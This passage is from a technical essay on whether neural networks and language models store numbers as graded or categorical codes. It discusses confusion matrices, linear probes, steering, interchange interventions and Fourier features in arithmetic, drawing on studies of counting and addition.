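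The fixed jump does matter for the nonsense words, because their smooth template used the difference in rank, which runs from 1 to 16, instead of the difference in logarithms. If the added jump was again 1.0, it equalled only one rank, and the two templates were nearly identical. A model that matched the jump template perfectly would then gain only 0.006, compared with 0.04 for real numbers. The small gains for nonsense words therefore do not show that their jump was smaller.

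### What the jump would do to errors

A code with such a jump is graded within each group and partly categorical between them. If noise is equal everywhere, its confusion matrix should have the usual band along the diagonal, but with few confusions between 9 and 10. Suppose that for other neighbouring numbers, noise carries a vector past the midpoint to the next number in 5% of cases. If the gap between 9 and 10 is 1.42 times as wide, this happens there in about 1% of cases, and if it is 2.29 times as wide, in less than 0.01%. A single adjacent share for the whole matrix would hide this difference.

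Cacioli could not test this prediction using the models' errors. When he asked which of two numbers was larger, four of the models were at least 99.9% accurate, and the other two answered at chance because they always preferred the same position. He therefore measured the difference between each model's scores for the two possible answers. In five of the six models, this difference was larger for pairs that crossed the boundary than for other pairs with the same logarithmic distance.

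To see whether the jump influences these comparisons, Cacioli trained a probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to separate the numbers below 10 from the rest, then pushed the model's activity in the direction the probe had found. The probe was 100% accurate, but it had only 17 averages to separate in a space of thousands of dimensions, where almost any division into two groups is possible. The push is better evidence, because at layer 5 it changed the difference between the two answer scores by 0.621, compared with 0.009 for pushes of the same size in random directions. At layer 16, the change was only 0.018.

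Cacioli concludes that the direction matters most in early layers, before those where the jump is clearest. But the size of the push was proportional to the length of the probe's weight vector. A probe needs smaller weights when the two groups are further apart, so the push may have been weakest where the gap was widest. The comparison with random directions is fair within a layer, but comparing layers would require pushes that cover the same fraction of the gap. The push also increased the difference between the scores at layer 5 and reduced it at layer 8, so the direction does not seem to have the same role throughout the model.

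## Can the errors arise in the answer and not in the stored number?

A network can store every number perfectly and still confuse neighbouring numbers, because the readout can add the errors afterwards. Any confusion matrix C can be produced this way, where C(i, j) is the fraction of inputs with true value i that lead to the answer j. The network stores each value as a one-hot vector without noise, and its readout finds the active unit i and picks the answer j with probability C(i, j). The network's expected confusion matrix is then C. For example, to imitate system A, the digit reader whose errors all fell on neighbours, the readout would turn a stored 4 into the answer 3 in 9% of cases, 4 in 82% and 5 in 9%.

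Language models already have a readout that can do this. Their last layer gives every possible answer a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e^score. If unit i gives answer j the score ln C(i, j), the probability of that answer is exactly C(i, j). For a stored 4, the scores would be −0.20 for 4, −2.41 for both 3 and 5, and very low for the rest.

Many experiments make the model always choose the highest-scoring answer. This network would then never make a mistake, so rerunning a test without random sampling shows whether sampling caused the errors. But a readout can produce the same matrix without randomness by using a feature unrelated to the number. For example, it could answer 3 for the darkest 9% of the images of a 4, 5 for the brightest 9%, and 4 for the rest.

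A graded store can also produce errors that spread evenly over all the digits. On a graded line with unit steps and noise of s = 0.1, the noise alone causes about six errors in ten million answers, too few to show a pattern. If the readout then picks its answers with system B's probabilities, the errors it adds are spread evenly.

A confusion matrix still sets a minimum for how accurately the number can be read from the store. If the answers are 82% accurate and the readout has no other access to the input, the best possible readout of the store must be at least 82% accurate. This limits how often the patterns for different values can overlap, but not the relative distances between them.

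The construction shows only what is possible. For ten digits, the readout has 90 free probabilities, while noise on a line produces the whole band of errors from a single number, s. If the same value of s predicts the errors under several conditions, the line is the better explanation. But a readout can also produce orderly errors without 90 arbitrary settings. Graded links do this in Krajcsi and colleagues' network for numerals.

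### Where a neighbouring error can enter

| Stage | How it produces a neighbouring error | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | An annotator records 4 for a video with 5 repetitions, and the network answers 5 | Use artificial items with an exact value, or have a second annotator check the errors |
| Input | A blurred 3 looks like a 4, or a video has too few frames to show every repetition | Keep the value fixed and make the input clearer |
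| Store | Noise moves the pattern for 4 towards the one for 5 | Check whether a probe for the true value makes the same mistake on the same trial |
| Readout | The stored pattern is right, but the network converts it into the wrong answer | Compare the answer with a probe on the same vector, or ask for the answer in another format |
| Answer habits | A popular answer happens to be next to the true value | Check how often the answer appears when the true value is far away, or ask the model to copy a given number |

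Label errors alone can produce what looks like a perfect band of confusions between neighbouring numbers. If 5% of the labels in a data set are one too high or too low, a system that makes no mistakes will appear to be 95% accurate, and all of its apparent errors will be off by one.

Comparing the probe's errors with the answer's, trial by trial, helps separate errors in the stored number from errors in the readout. Suppose each is wrong in 18% of trials, with half the errors one too high and half one too low. If their errors are independent, both give the same wrong number in only 1.6% of trials. If noise in a shared store causes all the errors, both give the same wrong number in up to 18% of trials. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Changing the answer format also helps, much as a second task with different buttons can separate brain activity for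 numbers from activity for finger movements in a scan.

Some tasks require a calculation between the input and the stored result, so one mistake, such as a wrong carry in addition, can also produce a neighbouring number.

### Counting repetitions in video

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, compared video models' answers with the output of a probe on the same vectors. Their benchmark has about 42,000 clips, each with 1 to 20 complete repetitions. About 32,000 come from exercise videos, and 10,000 are animations in which one feature changes periodically, such as a flashing disc or a swinging pendulum.

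They tested seven general-purpose video models. On exercise clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the two strongest, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, came within one of the true count 22.2% and 4.9% of the time. If these counts were equally common, guessing uniformly between 1 and 20 would score about 14%, and always answering 17 would score 43%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored below guessing because its answers were usually far from the true count. A specialised counting program scored 65.6% in the same range, so poor labels cannot explain the failure.

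For these two models, Khoshnoodi and Bargal used 1,000 labelled clips to train a linear classifier on the final-layer vector from which the model produces the first token of its answer. The table shows off-by-one accuracy on a set of exercise clips in which every count is equally common. The last row is for a hypothetical system that identifies only which of the three ranges is correct and always answers 3, 10 or 17.

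| | 1–6 repetitions | 7–13 | 14–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2: answer | 56.0% | 40.7% | 19.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2: probe | 68.0% | 39.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL: answer | 58.9% | 14.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL: probe | 58.9% | 37.9% | 39.4% |
| Uniform guessing | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Correct range only | 50% | 43% | 43% |

At high counts, both probes are much more accurate than the models' answers, so the final vector contains information that the answers don't reflect. The Cosmos probe was off by 2.49 repetitions on average, while a control probe trained on shuffled labels was off by 6.57, about what guessing would give. But the probes are not clearly more accurate than the system given only the range. This suggests that the stored counts are also imprecise, although probes with more training data might recover them more accurately.

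The gap is much larger on the animations, where the probes reached off-by-one accuracies of 91.4% and 92.5% and the models' answers reached 16.1% and 17.5%. The models' average errors nearly match those of a model that always says 3, which would be off by 1.5 repetitions in the lowest range, 7.0 in the middle and 14.0 in the highest. Cosmos was off by 1.51, 6.90 and 13.95, and Qwen by 1.50, 6.99 and 13.91. Always saying 3 would also give an off-by-one accuracy of 50% for low counts, so the models' 54% and 58% are weak evidence of counting.

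Khoshnoodi and Bargal made every animation four seconds long so that a probe could not use the duration. But the number of repetitions is then proportional to their speed, so a probe could do just as well using speed alone. Both models also appear to have received about 16 frames per animation. If the frames are evenly spaced, a disc that flashes 20 times looks exactly like one that flashes 4 times. The probe could tell such clips apart, so their frames must have differed somehow, but it could have done this by recognising 20 different patterns, without a count. The failure to answer "20" may therefore start with the frames the models received.

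The exercise clips are better evidence because their speed and duration vary. After accounting for duration, the Cosmos probe's estimates still correlated at 0.71 with the true count, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers. Having too few frames explains part of the error here too. For 20 repetitions, Cosmos's average error fell from 14.0 with one frame per repetition to 4.6 with eight. Khoshnoodi and Bargal point out that even with eight frames per repetition, the error grew with the count, from 2.5 at 5 repetitions to 4.6 at 20. As a share of the count, however, it fell from 49% to 23%.

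The models were also biased towards certain numbers. When they answered freely, 10 made up 13.7% of the answers and 12 made up 7.6%. When the researchers compared the models' scores for the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen was biased towards "fifteen" and Cosmos towards "eighteen" across the whole range of counts. Because the bias changed with the answer format, it probably arises in the readout. Khoshnoodi and Bargal link these biases to how common each number word is in text, but the correlation across 20 numbers was only 0.41, which could be due to chance.

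### Fixed answers and missing sums

Fixed answers also appear when small language models count words. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, and three got it wrong. One of these, Llama-3.2-1B, answered 8 for every list of 8 to 12 words and for a list of 15. The same answer is thus correct for 8 words, a neighbouring error for 9 and a distant error for 15.

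Linear probes nevertheless recovered the count almost perfectly from this model, with an R² above 0.99 in every layer. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to one processing block late in the network and concluded that the block overwrites a correct count. Two of the results make this doubtful for Llama-3.2-1B. When Venkatesh applied the model's own output weights to the vector entering the block, the highest-scoring number was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, and switching the block off never corrected a wrong answer. The probes could have relied on the length of the list, which always equals the count in these prompts.

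Llama-3.2-3B gives better evidence. It answered 14 for a list of ten words. Venkatesh replaced the output of a late block with its average output on lists of ten different words. After this change, the model answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words. Three answers are right and the other three are off by one, so the model seems to have had an approximate count even when it gave the fixed answer. Six lists are too few to tell whether the remaining errors come from a graded code.

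Other studies also found counts inside the network that did not appear in its answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), probes recovered the number of characters in a word, but the last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a probe on the image encoder with both the true number of objects and the model's answer. In a model trained on up to 50 objects, the probe stayed close to the true number up to 120 objects, but the gap between the probe and the answer grew sharply above 50. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) finds that probes for the true count level off early in the network, while probes for the model's own answer usually peak only in the final layers.

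Errors can also arise before the readout. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examined how DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 add two numbers they have to recall. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were readable even more often than when it was right, but their sum was almost entirely missing. The sum was among the two strongest numbers 10 to 16 times as often on correct trials as on incorrect ones. A better readout could not have fixed these errors, because the models had not formed the sum.

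A probe can hide a model's failure to calculate by doing the calculation itself. Sun and colleagues recovered correct sums from models that had answered wrongly, and considered whether the probes had read the two inputs and added them. They concluded that the probes probably refined partial, noisy information about the sum, and that their results did not show that the models had stored a clean answer.

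### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested counting in 205 language models. They showed each model a sequence such as "a, a, a" and asked for the number of items, increasing the length step by step. They defined counting capacity as the length up to which a model usually gives the exact count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. In the 77 models they tested both with and without written reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero.

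The loss was abrupt. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range equal to one tenth of the capacity, or about 5 items for a capacity of 50. Steady noise in a stored value would cause a much slower decline. If the noise has a standard deviation of w times the count n, and the model rounds the stored value, its accuracy is

2Φ(0.5 / (w · n)) − 1

If w is set so that accuracy is 50% at 50 items, accuracy would fall from 80% at 26 items to 20% at 133, a span more than twice the capacity. A constant chance of miscounting each item gives a similarly slow decline, from 80% at 16 items to 20% at 116. Something other than noise must therefore change near the limit to make accuracy drop abruptly. This could be the store or the readout, and either a graded or a categorical code could fail that way.

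The wrong answers fell into several groups, which differ in what they imply about the store.

Many answers were off by one to five items, as we would expect if the model stored a noisy graded count, but misjudging the size of a group can also produce a small error without any noise in a stored number. Dai and Fan examined 697 written reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 95 of them, the model had divided the sequence into groups and misjudged the size of the last one. In 434, the written reasoning did not explain the final answer, so we cannot tell from the traces where most of the errors arose.

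With more than about 100 items, some models' answers were off by about 100 or 50. A model might drop the hundred while writing the number, so Dai and Fan asked for the count in digits, in English words, as four separate digits, or as the last digit alone. Among the seven model configurations that followed these instructions, only Gemini 3.7 Flash made errors of 100. Past its capacity, 32 of its 47 wrong answers in digits were exactly 100 too low, as were 31 of 62 in words and 42 of 58 in separate digits.

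The hundred therefore did not disappear when the model wrote its final answer. When asked for only the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 cases, for sequences of up to 479 items. The test used only odd lengths, so guessing an odd digit would be right one time in five. Noise along a line would rarely shift a count by 100 and leave its last digit unchanged. This rules out a noisy value as the only store, but the model could still store a rough value together with a reliable last digit.

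Gemini reasons before it answers, so it could also have lost the hundred in its written reasoning. A copying test suggests that it loses its place in the sequence. When Gemini copied sequences without counting them, its copies were exact up to 420 items, but copies of longer sequences were 50 to 200 items short. Losing a block of items this way would produce errors of 100 however the model stores numbers.

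Other answers fell on the same round numbers regardless of the true count. A model that answers 50 whenever its count fails will be off by one when the true count is 49 or 51 and by 30 when it is 80, so these errors give no evidence about the distances between stored counts. In 125 of the 697 traces, the model listed items one by one but stopped at a round total, so written counting can produce such answers too.

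### Reading and changing the count inside six models

Dai and Fan also looked for the count inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They fitted linear regression probes to the vector at the final token of the prompt, in four layers of each model. For counts below each model's capacity, the best probes' rounded predictions matched the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last.

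Just past the capacity, the early-layer probes' estimates still rose with sequence length, but by only 0.3 to 0.5 per additional item in five of the models and 0.06 in the sixth. The last-layer estimates fell as the true count rose. No probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time, and the models' own answers were more accurate than that. The early layers therefore keep rough information about size, not an exact count that the readout fails to use. However, the probes were trained only on shorter sequences, so if the code changes direction at higher counts, that could also look like a loss of information.

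A probe's errors can also look graded in one layer of a network and not in another. In the earliest layers that Dai and Fan examined, a probe for the last digit of the count chose a neighbouring digit 27% to 79% of the time when it had not seen that count in training. It made this error less often in the second half of the network, and in three models it was right 61% to 85% of the time. The probe's confusion matrix therefore changed from layer to layer, whereas the model's answers to the same prompts produce only one matrix.

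Dai and Fan tested whether the answer depends on the readable count by shifting the final-token vector along the regression probe's direction. The answer almost never changed, even after large shifts. In the last layer of one model, a shift of 20 counts moved the vector by 57% of the distance between real vectors for different counts.

Copying the whole last-layer vector from a prompt with a different count transferred that prompt's answer in 20 of 20 trials per model. The answer still transferred when the researchers restored the original value along the direction from which a probe reads the count, but never when they copied only that direction. This direction accounts for 3% to 9% of the squared difference between two counts' vectors. A probe can therefore read the count from a part of the vector that the answer does not depend on, so the probe's errors may differ from the model's.

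Dai and Fan also moved the last-layer vector gradually from one count to another. The answer switched about halfway, usually without passing through the numbers in between. Of the 79 pairs with at least one number between them, a number near the starting one briefly became the top answer in six, and a number further from both ends did so in one. This pattern suggests categorical storage but doesn't establish it, because a straight path between two points on a curve can miss all the points between them. A straight path between opposite points on a circle, for example, goes through the centre. Last-layer vectors also transferred answers in much the same way when the models copied a number or looked one up, so this layer handles the output of numbers in general.

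Edits in the middle layers had more effect. Dai and Fan changed the vectors at every item position from some point in the sequence onwards, as if the running count were up to eight items higher or lower. In three of the six models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 per item shifted, but by at most 0.1 past the capacity. In the other three models, the answer hardly changed.

Another test replaced the vectors of the last few items with those from a sequence of a different length, starting in an early layer, and then added more items. In gpt-oss-20b, with eight items replaced, the answer continued exactly from the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases. The same method worked in 9 of 20 cases for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. The count that influences the answer is therefore spread over the recent items in these three models, so a probe at the final token can miss errors that arise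 in those items.

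## Which interventions show that a model uses a graded value?

To find out whether a model uses a graded value that a probe can read, researchers have to change the representation and check whether the output changes as predicted.

If a model stores numbers on a line and answers with the nearest one, moving the vector by three steps should change the answer by three, and a slightly inaccurate move should give a nearby number. Suppose researchers try to turn a stored 4 into a 9, but the change covers only 80% of the distance. On a line, the vector ends up at 8. In a one-hot code, which has a separate unit for each number, the unit for 9 is then at 0.8 and the unit for 4 at 0.2. A readout that picks the most active unit answers 9, and no partial change would make it answer with a number between 4 and 9. If the change covers 40% of the distance, the line gives 6 and the one-hot code still gives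 4.

The direction of the move matters too. If a network stores ten digits in a one-hot code, we can push a stored 4 along the direction of the regression probe with the smallest weights. The unit for 4 is still the most active after the probe's estimate has risen by 10. The answer changes only once the estimate has risen by 16.5, to just over 20, and it then jumps straight to 9. A similar mismatch between estimate and answer could be one reason why Dai and Fan's shifts along a probe's direction almost never changed the answer.

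A large push can also change answers by disturbing the model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which pushes a model from one language towards another, controls for this with random directions scaled to the same length as the intended push. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one under test. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a push can break the format of the answer, and that software that extracts numbers from the malformed answers then gives misleading results. Researchers should therefore count unreadable answers separately.

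*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) applied this logic to a graded property outside arithmetic, namely how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another. They found a direction for this property, and when they edited vectors towards chosen values, the model's preferences shifted systematically. The same vectors also contained error signals that the model did not use when producing text.

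### Swapping the count between two runs

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to repeat a quantity. Each sequence contains 1 to 20 items and then a trigger, after which the network must produce the same number of response tokens and then a stop signal. No token stands for a number, so the network has to work out the quantity from the sequence. The items differ from the response token in the main version, but another version uses the same token for both.

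Most of the study concerns two types of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM. They read one token at a time and carry information forward only in a hidden state, which usually has 128 units. Grant and colleagues left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training and analysed only networks with over 99% accuracy.

A simple program for this task keeps a single count. It adds 1 for each item, subtracts 1 for each response and stops at zero. To see whether the networks have such a count, Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). That study looked for variables with only two values, such as whether two things are equal, so the question of a graded code did not arise. For a count, the method works as follows:

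1. Run the network on two sequences, the source and the target, and stop each at a random point.
2. Multiply both hidden vectors by a rotation matrix Q, which is meant to collect everything about the count in a fixed set of coordinates.
3. Replace these coordinates in the target's vector with those from the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network continue the target sequence from there.
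5. Compare the continuation with what the program would produce if its count had changed in the same way.

In symbols, the new vector is

h_new = Q⁻¹[(1 − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source]

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. Before training, Q is an arbitrary rotation. Gradient descent adjusts it on 10,000 pairs of sequences until the continuations match the program as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs with an entirely correct continuation.

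For example, the network has seen three items in the source, so its count there is 3. In the target, it has seen one item and the trigger and has given one response, so its count is 0 and the next token should be the stop signal. After a successful swap, the network instead gives three more responses and then stops.

In the main task, swapping the count worked in 95% of tests with the GRUs and 99% with the LSTMs. Grant and colleagues compared this with a second program, which counts items and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Swapping its item count worked in only 48% of tests with the GRUs and 54% with the LSTMs. For the number of coordinates, they tried 16 and half of the total and kept the better one. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant of the method that learns this number during the search.

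### Is the swapped count graded?

A successful swap shows that the network uses a count, but not that the count is graded. The swap inserts a value that the same network produced in another run, which works whether the code is graded or categorical. A one-hot code for the counts 0 to 20 needs only 20 dimensions, so it would fit into 64 coordinates and could be swapped perfectly.

Grant and colleagues looked at when swaps failed. In a GRU with 128 units, the success rate fell fairly smoothly as the counts grew larger and as the difference between source and target increased. They call such a count graded, as opposed to one for which swaps fail equally often at all values, and they compare the pattern to the size and distance effects in people.

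An incomplete swap would explain the effect of distance. If it transfers a fraction f of the difference, the new count is

target + f · (source − target)

and it rounds to the right value as long as (1 − f) times the difference is below 0.5. With f = 0.96, swaps succeed for counts up to 12 apart, and more distant ones miss by one in the direction of the old count. In a one-hot code, losing 4% of the difference would have no effect at any distance.

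But other causes could produce the same decline. Small counts dominate the data, because a network passes through them on the way to every large one. If all quantities and all positions in a sequence are equally likely, a count of 1 makes up about 15% of the samples used to fit the rotation, and a count of 20 about 0.1%. Fewer than 3% of the pairs differ by 15 or more. Grant and colleagues mention this imbalance, in the data for both the networks and the fitted rotation, as a possible cause of the failures at large counts.

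The scoring could also contribute, because every token of the continuation has to be right. If the network had a 0.5% chance of an error at each token, it would finish correctly 99% of the time from a count of 1 but only 90% from a count of 20. In some test sequences, 12 more items followed the swap, so large counts would have exceeded the 20 items the networks were trained on unless the test capped the totals. Size and distance are also linked, since two counts can differ by 15 only if one of them is at least 15.

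The graphs show how often swaps failed but not where the network stopped after a failed swap. If the count is graded, an incomplete swap should make the network stop one or two responses too early or too late, toward the old count. A histogram of the stopping points would test this.

The best evidence for a graded count comes from swaps of a single coordinate. With a more flexible alignment, these swaps worked in 94% of tests with the GRUs and 92% with the LSTMs. They could not work on a one-hot code with a readout that picks the most active unit, because there is no single direction in which one step changes 4 to 5 and two steps change it to 6. Grant and colleagues also plotted the coordinate for an LSTM with 20 units. It moved in roughly equal steps, one way with each item and back with each response.

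The flexible alignment replaces the rotation with an invertible linear map, which can stretch the space as well as turn it. This makes it harder to tell which program a network follows:

| Network | Response token | Swapped quantity | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | different from items | single count | 95% | 99% |
| GRU | different from items | item count | 48% | 92% |
| GRU | same as items | single count | 37% | 99% |
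| GRU | same as items | item count | 25% | 97% |
| LSTM | different from items | single count | 99% | 99% |
| LSTM | different from items | item count | 54% | 98% |

With the linear map, both programs fit every network in the table. The single count equals the item count minus the response count, so a linear map can turn one description into the other. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score means that all interventions have the same effect in the program and in the network, and more than one program can meet that standard. A third program, which adjusts its step size to the quantity, fit less well even with the linear map, reaching only 72% and 89% in the GRUs for the two tasks. The ambiguity between the two well-fitting programs is less serious for the question of graded codes, because the variables in both are counts.

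Individual neurons that tracked the count did not reliably control the output. In the LSTM with 20 units, the activity of two neurons followed the count closely, but swapping their activity produced the right continuation in only 40% of tests. The failures showed no off-by-one pattern. Swapping a single coordinate that combined all the units succeeded in 83% of tests in a network of the same kind and size. Researchers recorded the activity of number neurons in monkeys and crows but did not swap it, so those recordings don't show whether the animals use these neurons to represent quantity.

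Small transformers solved the task by recomputing the total from the earlier tokens at each step, without keeping a running count. When Grant and colleagues replaced the whole vector at one position after the first of two layers, the continuation stayed the same in 96% of tests. If such a model stops one response too early, the error does not come from noise in a stored count.

Swaps can also combine parts of two vectors into one that the network would never form by itself, and the network's response to such a vector may be weak evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this risk.

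### Removing slow and fast waves from addition

Researchers can also remove part of the code and predict which errors will follow. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained the language model GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it was right 99.7% of the time. Each part of the model raises or lowers the scores of the possible answers from 0 to 520. Zhou and colleagues separated these contributions into waves along the number line. Slow waves, with periods above about 10, raise the scores of numbers of roughly the right size, while fast waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers with the right parity or last digit.

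A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes the vector at each position. The researchers then made the smallest change to each part's output that removed either the slow or the fast waves from its contribution. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Removed waves | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
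|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the slow waves from the MLPs made the model's answers wrong by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing the fast waves from attention caused only errors smaller than 6. Keeping only the slowest wave, with a period of 520, scattered the answers in a bell curve around the correct sum, and only about 3% were exactly right. When only the wave with period 2 was kept, the answer had the right parity 99.6% of the time.

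The removal experiment with GPT-2-XL is stronger evidence than the errors models make without intervention. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's were multiples of 10, but a wrong carry could also cause such errors. GPT-2-XL made almost no errors before the removals, so we know the removals caused the new ones. The two removals also had opposite effects, whereas general damage to the model would have produced a similar mix of errors in both cases.

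Part of the result follows from arithmetic. If only waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 remain, numbers with the same last digit get the same score. Any error must then be a multiple of 10, as long as the waves peak in the right place. The experiment shows that they do, and that the slow and fast waves come mainly from different parts of the model. But the waves are in the answer scores, so the result is better evidence of how the model assembles an answer than of how it stores the two inputs.

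A copy of GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on only the addition task supports the link between how a model encodes numbers and the errors it makes. This copy was right 94.4% of the time and showed no prominent fast waves. Its errors were all within 2 of the correct sum, and many were off by one. The architecture and task were the same for both models, so the difference comes from what the pretrained model had learned from text.

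### Later tests in other models

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their generalised helix in a similar way. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the one a fitted curve predicts for the right number, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose.

| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles only | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a second number | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
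| Dividing by 5 and rounding down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |

The smooth curve is a ninth-degree polynomial, which places similar numbers close together but has no fast waves. It works poorly for addition, where the answer depends on the exact number, but matches the helix on division, where 41 and 43 give the same answer. This suggests that the task determines which part of a mixed code matters. However, the measure is imperfect because it leaves out the scores of wrong answers. The smooth curve also scored 0.88 on judging whether a number is odd or even, compared with 0.98 for the actual vector, even though such a curve can't alternate between odd and even a hundred times.

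A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the flexibility of the fit doesn't explain the results. The helix fitted in the correct order also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out of the fit, and the tests gave similar results in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, combined swaps and waves in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August, and found that it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they moved the relevant coordinates from this month question into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the cases, these two kinds of answer made up over 60% of the results. We would expect errors of 100 if the swapped coordinates carry the last two digits and little about the overall size.

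They also trained probes for the waves using only addition problems, then used these probes to set the model's intermediate sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved to the chosen targets. But the intervention had to make the waves ten times as strong as usual, much as Levy and Geva's digit flip needed a factor of 19. The targets were also whole numbers, so the test does not show what would happen if the sum were set to 6.5.

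*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports tests on small models trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. The models still worked when only their average activity and five waves remained, but failed without those waves. Building such waves into a model by hand also helps it learn arithmetic better, according to work cited in *Convergent Evolution*.

### Leaving values out of the probe's training

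Two further tests are simpler. The first is to train a probe without one of the values and then check where the probe places it. If the code is graded, the probe should place that value between its neighbours. For example, we could leave out each of ten digits in turn and fit the regression probe with the smallest weights to the averages for the other nine.

| Digit left out | Estimate if the digits lie on a line | Estimate if the code is one-hot |
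|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

With the one-hot code, the probe estimates each digit as the average of the other digits. Its estimate for 4 is 4.6, which rounds to 5 and looks like a near miss, although the code has no order. Only digits near the ends of the scale clearly separate the one-hot code from the line. Across all ten digits, the estimates rise by 1 per digit for the line and fall by 0.11 per digit for the one-hot code.

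The same test can be run on a classifier, whose formula doesn't include a number line. A classifier trained without any 7s has to label a 7 as some other digit. If it stores digits along a line with moderate noise, it will almost always choose 6 or 8, while with a one-hot code it will choose one of them in two of nine cases, or 22%. If it stores digits on a circle and the 9s are left out of training instead, it would label some 9s as 8 and others as 0.

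Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a version of this test on GPT-J. They fitted a line and a circle of period 100 to the numbers below 100 that do not end in 3, then projected the numbers that do end in 3 into the same space. Each landed roughly in its correct place, with 93 falling between 89 and 95. This is good evidence of order, but the positions were accurate only to within a few steps, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring numbers apart.

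The test does not require mistakes, so it works for models that are nearly always right. But the model has still learned the missing value. Grant and colleagues ran a stricter test by leaving quantities out of the network's own training, and the networks handled them even so. However, a network that counts to 5 passes through 4 on the way, so stopping at 4 was the only new part.

### Adding noise of known size

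The second test adds random noise to the stored vectors and checks whether the errors spread as the code predicts. System A, the digit reader that is right 82% of the time, behaves like a line with noise of s = 0.37. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of n along the line, the total becomes √(0.37² + n²), and the formulas then give the error rate and the adjacent share with no parameters left to fit. The table compares the line with a one-hot code that starts at the same accuracy and receives the same noise in every unit.

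| Added noise n | Line: wrong answers | Line: adjacent share | One-hot: wrong answers | One-hot: adjacent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | over 99.9% | 18% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 96% | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 64% | 75% | 68% | 22% |

If the share of errors that land on adjacent numbers declines as predicted at several noise levels, quantity stored along a line explains the errors better than a readout that merely prefers neighbouring answers. A noise model can also fail when checked against data, as the noisy-carry formula did when Bolton and colleagues applied it to multiplication.

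Added noise can also distinguish codes that look alike in an ordinary confusion matrix. In a one-hot code with s = 0.25 and negatively correlated noise in neighbouring units, more than half of the errors fall on neighbouring numbers. Adding independent noise of 0.5 to every unit outweighs the correlation and lowers that share to about a quarter. In a code that places the numbers along a line, the share would stay at 98% under the same two amounts of noise.

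To apply the test to a real model, the researcher has to measure the distance between the averages for neighbouring numbers and use this distance, or step, as the unit of noise. Adding noise in all directions can be a problem in large models. With 4,096 units, noise of half a step per unit moves the vector by about 32 steps, which may take it far from anything the model normally produces. A safer method is to add noise only within the few dimensions that separate the averages and compare the result with equally strong noise in random directions. If both impair the model equally, the errors are not evidence of how it encodes quantity.

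### A procedure that starts from a confusion matrix

A researcher who has only a confusion matrix can proceed in this order:

1. Count the errors on different items, not the trials. If the baseline is 20% and the true adjacent share is 40%, it takes about 35 independent errors to have an 80% chance of a significant result. With only three possible values, the matrix can't settle the question at all.
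2. Check the labels of the misread items, and rerun the test without random sampling of answers. Neighbouring errors that disappear at this stage came from the annotators or from the sampling.
3. Fit the quasi-independence model and shuffle the wrong answers. If the adjacent share is no higher than this baseline, the matrix gives no evidence of a graded code, although very strong noise could be hiding one.
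4. Look at the whole matrix. A band that widens with the value suggests a logarithmic line, errors between 0 and 9 suggest a circle, and errors of 10 or 100 suggest separate digits, periodic features or carrying mistakes.
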